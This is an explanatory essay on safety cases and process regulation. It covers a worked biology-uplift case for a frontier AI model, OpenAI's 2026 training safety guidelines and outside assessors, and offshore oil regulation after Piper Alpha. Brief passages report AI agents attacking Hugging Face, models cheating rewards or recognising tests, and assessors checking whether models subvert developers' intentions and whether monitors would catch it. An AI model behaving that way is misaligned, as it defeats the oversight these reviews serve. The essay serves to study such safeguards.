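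More specific planning duties make omissions easier to see. Massachusetts asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, and two inspectors could easily disagree about what that means. The Environmental Protection Agency's chemical-accident rule lists eight subjects that operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and restarting, so an inspector can see at once if one is missing. But a firm can write a useless paragraph on each subject, and a long enough list takes away the flexibility that made process regulation attractive. Regulators have often kept the binding rule general and put the details in non-binding guidance, though firms may treat the guidance as binding to be safe.

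### Auditors whom the firm pays

A regulator without enough experts can let firms hire private auditors. An auditor who specialises in one kind of facility may understand it better, and check it more cheaply, than a government inspector who covers many kinds. If audits are voluntary and most firms choose to have one, those that refuse may be the riskier ones, and the regulator can send its own staff to them first.

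The drawback is that the auditor works for the firm it is judging. Coglianese and Lazer, writing soon after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, expect private certifiers to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors because they want to satisfy their clients. They argue from incentives and offer no data comparing the two. But New Zealand's leaky buildings are a reason to take the argument seriously, because property developers there could choose a private certifier. A regulator that relies on private auditors has to find out whether the firm complied and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed.

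In frontier AI, the small number of developers makes the conflict of interest worse. An auditor of chemical plants may have hundreds of clients and lose little if one leaves, but an auditor with three AI developers as clients could lose a third of its business by writing one honest report. Developers could also punish a strict auditor by restricting its access to their models, even if they weren't paying it.

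Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer under a contract with five years left, and expects to lose the contract if it reports a serious violation. Reporting the violation would cost it $10 million. If the regulator repeats one audit in ten, and the repeat audits always catch concealed violations, the fine for concealment must exceed $100 million to outweigh that loss. A small auditing firm would go bankrupt before paying that much. If the regulator repeats half the audits, a fine of just over $20 million is enough, and a regulator overseeing only a handful of developers could afford to repeat that many.

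A regulator could reduce the conflict more directly by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy on developers. The Environmental Protection Agency has tried using insurers' loss-prevention engineers to audit chemical plants. An insurer has a financial reason to find hazards because it pays for accidents up to the policy limit. Its incentive to prevent a catastrophe whose cost would exceed any policy is also too weak.

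## Writing and reviewing a safety case

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its evidence supports the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. Without that explanation, an inspector can find every statement in a developer's risk plan true and still not know whether the model is safe enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, adapted the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They insist that the conclusion be about an outcome, namely that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. A developer can still release a dangerous model after following every design standard and running the best available tests.

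A developer's safety framework is a policy for all its models, whereas a safety case covers one system. The developer can build the case on the framework, but then it has to defend the framework too. If the policy allows the release of any model that scores below 60 on some test, the developer must explain why a model that scores 59 is safe enough.

### The steps in order

The developer starts by defining the system and its setting: how it trained the model, which safeguards are on, who will have access and how long the case is valid. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. They allow for a year of improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for some additional training. Beyond that margin, the developer must write a new case. A general-purpose model is hard to define this way because nobody can examine every possible use, so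 a developer may have to write its case for one application instead of for general release.

The next part of the safety case is the top claim, along with the level of risk that counts as acceptable. In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A developer couldn't show from a track record alone that the risk is lower, since by the 3/*n* rule that would take 30 million years without such an event. It would have to calculate the figure from assumptions or use a proxy, such as a capability threshold. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to rely on proxies and broad qualitative claims. They think the regulator should normally set the objective, and that if the developer sets it, the reviewer should assess that choice too.

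The developer then divides the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it. Clymer and colleagues proposed four lines of argument in 2024: that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried (inability), that outside measures would stop it (control), that it reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have vouched for it (deference). Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments but that more capable models would eventually cross the thresholds. They found no well-established methods for the other three.

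Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the reasoning and evidence beneath it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. A diagram helps a reader spot a missing step. In one published template for AI, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results rule out an attack.

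Evidence can include tests, mathematical models, expert judgements and records of how the developer makes decisions. The developer has to describe how it produced each item so that others can try to reproduce it. It also has to state how confident it is in each claim and what would undermine it. Engineers keep a hazard log for dangers they have found but not yet dealt with.

Someone other than the author must then challenge the case. Buhl and colleagues propose that, inside a company, one team write the case, another review it and senior managers make the decision. They also suggest an outside group could write a rival "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous.

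A developer should keep checking its safety case after approval. If the case relies on a safeguard that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests, the developer should check whether it still does so with real users. The developer should revise the case when someone finds a new way around the safeguards or when the system is substantially upgraded. It should also revise the case on a fixed date, in case nobody notices either of these changes.

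### A worked example: novices and biological weapons

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new chat model to the public for a year without releasing its weights. The developer claims that the model cannot materially help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer, the trial results and the limits below are invented.

"Novice" and "materially" both need definitions, and OpenAI's 2025 policy offers a starting point. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reached the "High" level for biology if it could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The policy counted anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice.

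The choice of 2021 matters because, if developers compared each model with the chatbots already on the market, every new one might help only slightly more than the last. Ten such models could each pass, even though together they had made novices far more dangerous. The invented developer therefore compares its model with ordinary internet search. It defines material help as a rise of more than 5 percentage points in the share of novices who can complete a harmless laboratory exercise requiring similar skills. It will make the claim only if the whole 95% confidence interval for that rise lies below the limit.

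Because this is an inability argument, the developer can't count refusals as evidence for it. It has to test a version of the model that answers every request.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has identified the main ways the model could help a novice. | A risk study, checked by outside biologists | An expert or an incident reveals an important way that the study left out |
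| 2. The model can't give reliable advice on the problems that usually stop novices. | Its answers to unpublished questions, marked by specialists | It scores above the agreed limit on a new set of questions |
| 3. Novices with the model do little better in practice. | A randomised trial of the harmless exercise | New results push the top of the confidence interval above 5 points |
| 4. The tests brought out the model's full ability. | Attempts by skilled users to get better answers; checks for signs that the model recognised the tests | Somebody gets much better answers with a new prompt or tool |
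| 5. The model won't improve beyond the safety margin during the year. | Forecasts from earlier models; a record of every upgrade | An upgrade exceeds the margin, or someone steals the weights and can train the model further |

The developer first runs its trial with 80 people. Two of the 40 with only internet search complete the exercise, and so do three of the 40 with the model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, by Newcombe's method, runs from about −10 to +15 percentage points. Reporting only that the model made no significant difference would be careless, because the model might have quadrupled the success rate from 5% to 20%. The trial therefore can't support sub-claim 3.

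The developer repeats the trial with 200 people in each group, and ten in each group succeed. The top of the interval falls to 4.6 points, which is just low enough to support the claim. If one more person in the group with the model had succeeded, the top would have been 5.2 points, and the developer would have had to drop the claim or run a larger trial.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring from the exercise whether someone could build a weapon, and adding participants doesn't strengthen it. The exercise might leave out the task for which the model is most useful, and nobody can responsibly find out by having novices try to build a weapon. Volunteers may also give up after an afternoon, while someone planning an attack could keep asking questions for months. Outside biologists can judge how closely the exercise resembles the dangerous work, but the argument then depends heavily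 on their opinion, and the developer should say so in the safety case.

The result also falls far short of showing that the risk is below the one-in-ten-million threshold. Suppose the true rise is 4 points, within the limit, and that one in a thousand of the additional people who can complete the exercise could go on to kill 1,000 people. Each serious attempt would then add a risk of 1 in 25,000, so staying below the threshold would require no more than one serious attempt every 400 years. The developer has evidence for its proxy claim, but it would mislead its reviewer if it printed the threshold beside that claim as though the trial had shown both.

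Before release, the developer should write down the conditions for withdrawing the model, because afterwards the developer will have customers to lose and a reason to dismiss any bad result as a fluke. If any of the five sub-claims turns out to be unsupported, the argument fails. The developer would then have to restrict or withdraw the model until it had repaired the case or argued convincingly that its safeguards were sufficient.

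### What the reviewer looks for

A reviewer has to check whether the sub-claims imply the top claim and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. Buhl and colleagues also want the reviewer to verify some of the evidence, for example by repeating selected evaluations. This requires access to the model and the power to demand information. The reviewer should choose which tests to repeat, because otherwise the developer will offer its most reliable ones.

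Hidden assumptions are often in the parts that seem too obvious to discuss. The biology case assumes that novices work alone, though three friends working together with a model might succeed where each would fail. It also assumes that the group without the model had no help from AI. If some of them used another company's chatbot at home, the trial would understate how much the new model helps.

Missing hazards are harder to find because the safety case doesn't mention them. The top claim covers novices and biological weapons, so it gives no assurance about trained biologists or chemical weapons. That is not an error in the argument, but a manager who remembers only that "the biology case passed" may approve a release the case doesn't support. To catch missing hazards, the reviewer can list the hazards before reading the developer's list.

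Some evidence is accurate but irrelevant. In the biology case, a developer might add that its released model refuses 99% of dangerous questions. This would matter in a control argument, but it doesn't show whether the model can help. A high refusal rate may even suggest that the developer expected the answers to be useful.

A reviewer can also be confident in each part of a safety case without having good reason to be as confident in the whole. Suppose the reviewer is 90% sure of each of the five sub-claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. It could be as high as 90% if the sub-claims can only fail together, or as low as 50% if no two can fail together. A reviewer who reports being "90% confident throughout" has not told the decision-maker how likely it is that all five are true, or how the doubts are related.

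The people best able to find such faults may work for the developer. Buhl and colleagues point out that an internal safety team knows the models well but lacks independence, while an ethics board is more independent but has less time and hands-on knowledge.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe next to one of the tanks. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft about a year earlier. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined how the safety case had missed the danger.

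Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. It didn't make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence, whose project team failed to notice. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without properly reading the reports.

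The safety case was an opportunity to find dangerous design faults that were already decades old, and three organisations wasted it. Each could also take comfort from the others' involvement. An AI company could make the same mistake by starting from the fact that its last four models caused no known disaster and treating the safety case for the fifth as a formality.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision, and cite an engineer's 2008 complaint about safety cases that end up as "shelf-ware". Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases need a capable reviewer, and warn decision-makers not to rely on them heavily until one exists. This is sound advice, but QinetiQ, which reviewed the Nimrod safety case, had plenty of technical skill and failed because it did not read the material it was reviewing. A regulator can prevent that only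 by checking the reviewer's work as well.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to notice evidence in their favour and explain away the rest. She recommended that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis, and design out the dangers they find.

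An author who wants to release the model might stop at "no significant difference" in the small biology trial, while one looking for danger would ask how large the difference could still be.

Defenders of safety cases give two replies, and neither goes far enough. The first is that the method already starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, but a developer can state that presumption and then look only for reasons to overturn it. The second is that authors should record whatever might defeat their claims, but they tend to record the doubts they can answer.

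A better reply is to give the search for faults to someone who gains by finding them, as the rival risk case would. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This usefully corrects the history, but it doesn't show that a second document would fail. A regulator could pay an outside team to look for faults in the biology case, whether or not the result was called a risk case.

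Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, has made a similar criticism of safety cases for AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that established practice already requires engineers to gather this evidence throughout development. If so, Greenblatt's criticism applies to poor safety cases, though a hurried developer may write a poor one.

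Experience can't settle the dispute yet. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to produce for rare accidents. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but the people who worked on the Nimrod safety case presumably thought so too.

### Safe by design or safe when tested

Feakins and colleagues published their comparison of AI safety cases with established practice in March 2026. Their main complaint is that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In most of the AI work they reviewed, the developer finishes a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its design. They also test whether it can survive hitting a bird, but test flights without a crash would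 not be enough for the engine to be accepted.

For the biology case, this means the developer would start before training by asking whether it could leave dangerous material out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues think it can't remove all of that material, given how much data a model needs. The developer would therefore also train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further safeguards for any dangerous material left in. At the end, a named person would accept the remaining risk or pay for more work. This goes beyond an inability argument, because the model's refusals now count as evidence of safety.

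The sequence would give a reviewer a record of what the developer did at each stage and why. But Feakins and colleagues' example lists measures without estimating how much each one reduces the risk.

They also suggest the ALARP principle for cases where even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the severity seem infinite. ALARP doesn't solve that problem, because if the harm is infinite, no precaution is too expensive and the developer can never release anything. Someone first has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a limit on its probability.

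The complaint about timing applies less to Buhl and colleagues than to some other work. In 2024 they advised developers to sketch the safety case when planning a training run and to keep it up to date after release, though they said little about how.

### What developers do now

When Buhl and colleagues wrote, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and four had done so. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to theirs. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before publicly releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. That version also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company reviews its own cases,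 and outsiders can't tell how many have failed.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also leaves the decision to the company. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which focuses on training rather than release. OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

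OpenAI's guidelines cover how to train models, contain agents and monitor what they do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Developers should also track how often models recognise a test, and set a rate at which they will stop the run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public deployment.

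Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The performance reviews of the managers responsible for a run would also cover its safety case. An individual veto is stronger than a recommendation that leaders can reject. Still, everyone with a veto would work for the developer, and a manager who stops a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars may expect to be criticized for it in the same performance review.

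In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough but thought fully carrying them out would be a great improvement. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

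Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It described their work as "complementing our safety cases", according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
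2. Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims move the argument far from inability, because Apollo is asking whether models would work against their developers rather than whether they could. The third claim also depends on the fourth, since a company learns little from finding no attempts at subversion if it can't detect the reasoning behind them.

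The assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of them can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These terms are better than the Nimrod's adviser needed to do its job, but they make it harder to find by chance a problem that the company hasn't thought to mention.

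*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published by the Greek outlet InfoCom on 1 December, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. They did not specify who would enforce this. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outside reviewers can't check them.

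## What offshore oil and gas regulation shows

AI developers that write safety cases still decide for themselves whether those cases are good enough. But since the 1990s, oil companies in British waters have needed a government regulator to accept a safety case for each platform and drilling rig. Norway and the United States regulate the same industry differently, so the three countries allow a rare comparison of regulatory styles in an industry where one accident can kill more than a hundred people.

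### Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's diagnosis

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump, unaware that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked from the temporary cover and exploded. The explosions and fires killed 167 people.

Britain introduced detailed offshore safety rules after its first offshore rig, the Sea Gem, collapsed in 1965 and killed 13 workers. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* (Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp) says these rules encouraged a "compliance mentality", in which a company that had met every requirement had little reason to study the dangers of its own platform. In 1980 a government committee considered moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, but recommended leaving it with the Department of Energy, which also promoted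 oil production.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster. Department of Energy inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion. Cullen's 1990 report called their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use", as Steinzor (2011) recounts in *Lessons from the North Sea*. The inspectors had missed several obvious faults. Cullen accepted that the department was short of staff and guidance, but he doubted that this kind of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety. For example, the night shift would still not have known what the day shift had removed from the pump, even if inspectors had strictly enforced a rule about pump design.

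Cullen made 106 recommendations, including that HSE take over from the Department of Energy and that goals and safety cases replace most of the detailed rules, as in Norway. The government did both. The safety-case regulations followed in 1992, with new versions in 2005 and 2015. Because Britain changed its regulator and its regulatory style at about the same time, nobody can be sure which change caused any later improvement.

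### What an operator submits and what acceptance means

A British offshore safety case usually runs to several hundred pages, according to officials and industry representatives who briefed the Transportation Research Board committee. It describes the installation, its surroundings and the company's chain of command. It analyses the major hazards, explains how the operator will control them and check its safety-critical equipment, and shows how people would escape. It also summarises how workers took part in writing it.

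HSE rarely just passes or fails a safety case. The law directs it to help operators improve weak cases, and its specialists usually challenge an operator's decision by asking for more detail or a better justification. They review about 100 cases a year, and HSE bills operators for the time.

Acceptance of a safety case means HSE believes the operator can control its major hazards, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The operator breaches the regulations if it breaks a commitment in the accepted case, but not merely because an accident happens. It must review the case thoroughly every five years, or sooner if something significant changes, such as the installation's owner.

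Much of a safety case relies on existing standards. British evacuation regulations, for example, require only that an installation have the means for people to leave safely. HSE's code of practice recommends enclosed lifeboats with places for 150% of the people on board. Operators can comply by following the code, but they may use another method if they justify it. The Transportation Research Board found that operators often cite their commitment to follow an industry standard as evidence that they have controlled a risk. Operators therefore need original reasoning mainly for the unusual features of their installations.

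In 2015 HSE found more than 750 failures to comply through 135 planned inspections and 92 investigations offshore. It issued only 35 enforcement notices because it resolved the other problems less formally. The counts alone aren't enough to tell whether this approach was efficient or too lenient.

### How ALARP works

Under ALARP, an operator can refuse a precaution only if it would cost grossly more than it is worth. An operator that follows good practice, such as the lifeboat code, must still consider whether it could reasonably do more.

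Steinzor reports that HSE's guidance for that second step has included a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year on each worker's risk of death, and a value of £6 million for each death averted. The guidance valued a life at £1 million and multiplied that by six so that the operator has to spend well beyond the point where costs equal benefits.

Suppose a fire wall would cost £2 million and halve the yearly chance of a fire that kills 50 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The wall would avert an expected 0.025 deaths a year, or 0.5 deaths over the 20 years the platform has left. At £6 million per death averted, the operator should be willing to pay up to £3 million, so it has to build the wall. If the platform had only four years left, the most it should be willing to pay would be £600,000, and it could refuse.

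The calculation is only as reliable as its probability estimates. If the operator estimated the original chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the most it would have to pay over 20 years would drop to £300,000. Engineers have leak records and fire tests to help them choose between those estimates, but an AI developer deciding whether to pay for better containment has no comparable record for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

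Steinzor overstates her case that the British figures are far laxer than American law allows. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is the most HSE will tolerate for a worker, and the duty to reduce risk continues below that limit. She also writes in her abstract that operators need spend no more than $1.5 million to save a life, although the guidance she describes implies about $9.5 million. She is more persuasive about who does the calculations. Technical experts far from the rig prepare them, which fits poorly with the claim that safety cases build a culture of safety from the bottom up.

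### Norway's goals

Norway changed its approach to regulation after the Alexander L. Kielland rig capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people. Its rules are now mostly functional requirements, which state what equipment must achieve. For example, a platform's gas release system must stop a dangerous build-up of pressure from escalating and release gas without serious harm to people or equipment. The regulator's guidelines name industry standards that meet the requirement.

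An operator needs the regulator's consent before drilling or making a major modification. Its application contains much the same material as a British safety case and a statement from the employees' elected representatives. The regulator also places teams of specialists in operators' onshore offices, where they meet staff regularly and check whether the company is keeping its promises.

Functional requirements can outlast a particular technology. When an operator wants to use a new method, Norwegian rules require it to set criteria for development, testing and use, and to test under realistic conditions. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator, report that a 2013 official review found the regime had coped well with major technological change. But they have met developers of AI for offshore use who didn't know that they had to qualify new technology before deploying it. In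 audits of automated operations, they also found little awareness of the safety risks of AI.

### What changed in the United States after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. The disaster killed 11 workers and released about 5 million barrels of oil. A national commission concluded that hundreds of pages of technical requirements could not deal adequately with the risks of new deepwater technology.

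Before the disaster, the US regulator had concluded from incident reports and inspection records that detailed rules did not ensure good communication between operators and contractors or systematic study of the hazards of each job. It proposed a management-system rule in 2006 but did not issue it until six months after the disaster. The government also split the agency, which had both leased drilling areas and regulated safety, much as Britain had moved safety regulation out of its Department of Energy.

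The new rule requires each operator to have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS). The operator must analyse hazards, write operating procedures, train staff, control changes and investigate incidents. Unlike a British safety case, the system doesn't need the regulator's acceptance before work starts. At first, operators audited themselves. Many adopted standard packages and seemed more interested in documenting a system than in using it, so the regulator required outside audits. It let a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's own trade association, accredit the auditors.

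Most other US offshore rules remained technical. They set out in a detailed table how to cement the steel casing that lines a well, and specify where to test its pressure. They require particular safety devices and gas monitors, and refer to industry standards for cranes, platforms and blowout preventers, the large valves that seal a well in an emergency. Signs that warn of hydrogen sulphide must be yellow with black lettering, which is sensible because workers move between platforms and need to recognise the signs at once. *Backtracking on Safety* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2022) describes how the first Trump administration rolled back some of the rules adopted after 2010.

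The Transportation Research Board's figures, mostly from 2015 and 2016, show how differently the three regulators work.

| | Britain | Norway | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms and mobile rigs | About 320 | About 140 | About 2,160 |
| Regulator's staff | About 125 in HSE's offshore division | 170 | 850, including 120 inspectors and 130 engineers |
| Typical inspection | Two or three days, announced, by specialists | Continuing contact, plus announced visits | A few hours, sometimes unannounced, with a checklist |

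Norway's regulator had more than one staff member for each installation, while the American regulator had about one inspector or engineer for every nine. Many American platforms are small and have no crew at night, so they need less attention, but with so few staff the American regulator could hardly have copied the Norwegian approach.

### What the accident figures can and can't show

The British offshore sector had one accident that killed more than 100 people between 1965 and 1988, Piper Alpha, and none between 1993 and 2025. If the reforms after Piper Alpha had achieved nothing, and such accidents still happened at random about once every 24 years, the chance of having none in those 33 years would be e^(−33/24), or about 25%. The record is therefore only weak evidence that Britain's regime prevents disasters.

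Smaller accidents provide more data, but the data are hard to compare across countries. The Transportation Research Board reports nearly four deaths a year in US waters from 2009 to 2016 and about 0.7 in British waters from 2007 to 2015, but only the American figure includes helicopter crashes. Two crashes, in 2009 and 2013, killed 20 people travelling to or from British installations, and adding them raises the British average to about 2.9. Leaving out Deepwater Horizon would lower the American average to about 2.5. Which country looks safer therefore depends on whether one counts these three accidents, even before adjusting for the size of each workforce.

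Rates per hour worked adjust for the size of the workforce, and they favour Europe. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* describes three comparisons from the national commission's report.

| Source of data | Period | US or North American fatality rate compared with Europe's |
|---|---|---|
| International Association of Drilling Contractors | 2004–09 | 5 times as high |
| International Association of Oil & Gas Producers | 2004–09 | Nearly 4 times as high |
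| International Regulators' Forum | 2007–09 | 8 times as high |

According to the legal scholar Weaver, the commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. All three sources show a gap in the same direction, so it is probably real. But the US industry also differs in having many small operators working old shallow-water platforms and no unions for its offshore workers. Also, most offshore deaths come from accidents such as crane failures and helicopter crashes, which a company can be good at preventing while neglecting its wells. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) recommends watching for failures of the controls that prevent major accidents.

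Oil and gas leaks are one such failure, and Piper Alpha began with one. British operators reported 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, 192 of them major. Acheampong and colleagues report that major leaks fell from an average of 19 a year in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12. The number of minor leaks was more erratic, possibly because the reporting of small leaks varies more between operators than the reporting of large ones.

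Acheampong and colleagues modelled the number of leaks per installation from 1995 to 2011, grouping installations by type, age, location and water depth to allow for changes in the industry. They found that leaks per installation fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period, and they credit the safety-case regime and the companies' commitment. But the downward trend was no longer statistically significant once they added the oil price to the model. The price matters because companies may cut spending on safety when oil is cheap. It rose over much of the same period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of time.

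The timing also raises doubts about whether the 1992 regulations reduced leaks. When Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately, leaks per installation stayed within about 8% of the 1995 level until 2004 and were about 40% lower by 2008 to 2010. If the regulations caused that fall, they took more than a decade to do it. The 2011 estimate is nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks more like a problem with the data or the model than a real change. The study also has no leak data from before the reforms and no comparison group of similar installations that the reforms didn't cover.

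Norway's regulator combines leaks, fires, well-control problems and other events into a single index, giving more weight to the more dangerous ones. Using this index, it estimated that the risk of a major accident had fallen by about half in a decade. Lootz and colleagues report that the underlying indicators improved between 1991 and 2023. They also warn that such events provide too little information about future catastrophes, which may come as a surprise. The regulator is also, in effect, assessing its own performance.

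The worldwide evidence is less encouraging. An analysis by the consultancy DNV GL, published in the industry magazine E&P, found that fatality rates reported by regulators did not consistently improve between 2008 and 2012. Insurance claims for large property losses in the oil and gas industry had not clearly fallen since 1994 either, though the claims came from countries with many different regulatory regimes.

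Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, compares the three countries and finds some theoretical support for management rules and liability, but concludes that the limited data available cast doubt on whether management rules work better than prescriptive ones. Officials, companies and unions told the Transportation Research Board that the North Sea reforms had reduced the risk of disaster, but admitted that they couldn't easily measure the effect. Their agreement is some evidence, since unions had been sceptical at first, but it is still the opinion of people who helped to build the system.

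### Montara and the American objections

Australia, like Britain, adopted offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha. On 21 August 2009, a well at the Montara field off north-western Australia began to leak oil and gas. All 69 workers escaped, but the leak lasted more than ten weeks. The official inquiry reported in 2010 that the operator, PTTEP Australasia, had not properly tested the cement at the bottom of the well and had fitted only one of two caps meant to act as further barriers. The inquiry also criticised the Northern Territory's regulator for approving the company's plans without enough scrutiny.

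The regulatory approach behind safety cases failed, even if the safety cases themselves were not at fault. A national agency reviewed the safety cases, while the Northern Territory's regulator was responsible for the integrity of wells. But the well plan, like a safety case, was a document that the company wrote and a regulator had to accept. Dividing responsibility made things worse, and Australia later put wells under the national regulator. An AI law could create a similar gap if one agency reviewed a model's release and another reviewed its use inside the company.

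Steinzor argues that the United States should not import safety cases. BP, which operated the Deepwater Horizon well, was one of the biggest companies in the North Sea and had years of experience with the British safety case system. She asks why, if safety cases really changed a company's culture, BP did not take that culture to the Gulf of Mexico. BP's conduct in the Gulf is strong evidence that safety cases don't permanently change how a company behaves. It doesn't show that they fail where they are required, since BP had no British regulator to satisfy there.

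She also cites an internal HSE audit from 2005 that suggested "alarming neglect" of the equipment that keeps North Sea platforms safe. A safety case can identify the valves that prevent a disaster while the operator lets them rust. Leaks began to fall clearly only after the audit, so the improvement may be due more to inspectors checking equipment than to the safety cases HSE had accepted years before.

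Her objection to secrecy applies to AI too. The public can't read British safety cases, and she says even worker representatives may see the whole document only in limited circumstances. Operators must consult workers' safety representatives but don't have to accept their proposals. An official from a coastal community told the Transportation Research Board that companies have too much freedom to judge how far they should reduce risk. Confidentiality makes it easier for operators to discuss their weaknesses candidly with HSE, but outsiders then have to trust HSE to question operators rigorously.

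Steinzor would instead require the best available fail-safe technology, publish compliance documents and impose heavy civil and criminal liability. In 2010 CSIS, a Washington think tank, summarised the opposite view, that safety cases reduce the knowledge gap between regulators and a technically advanced industry by making companies prove they have dealt with the problems. Safety cases only reduce that gap if the regulator understands the proof. When Steinzor wrote, the United States had 55 to 60 inspectors for about 3,500 facilities in the Gulf, and even after the agency grew, most of its inspectors were used to checklists.

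A commentary from Duke University warns that a manager may save money on one precaution because the plan suggests that others are controlling the risk, which is the same false comfort as in the Nimrod case.

### Did the two factors drive the reforms?

Offshore oil and gas meets one of Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions for process regulation, because disasters are too rare to measure. It only partly meets the other, which is that firms differ or their technology changes. Reservoirs, water depths, weather and the mix of contractors vary, but most wells use the same basic steps and similar blowout preventers. The theory would therefore suggest prescriptive rules for common equipment and process regulation for each installation's combination of hazards. All three countries have roughly this arrangement. Bennear finds that they are converging on a mixture of prescriptive rules, management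 rules and strict liability.

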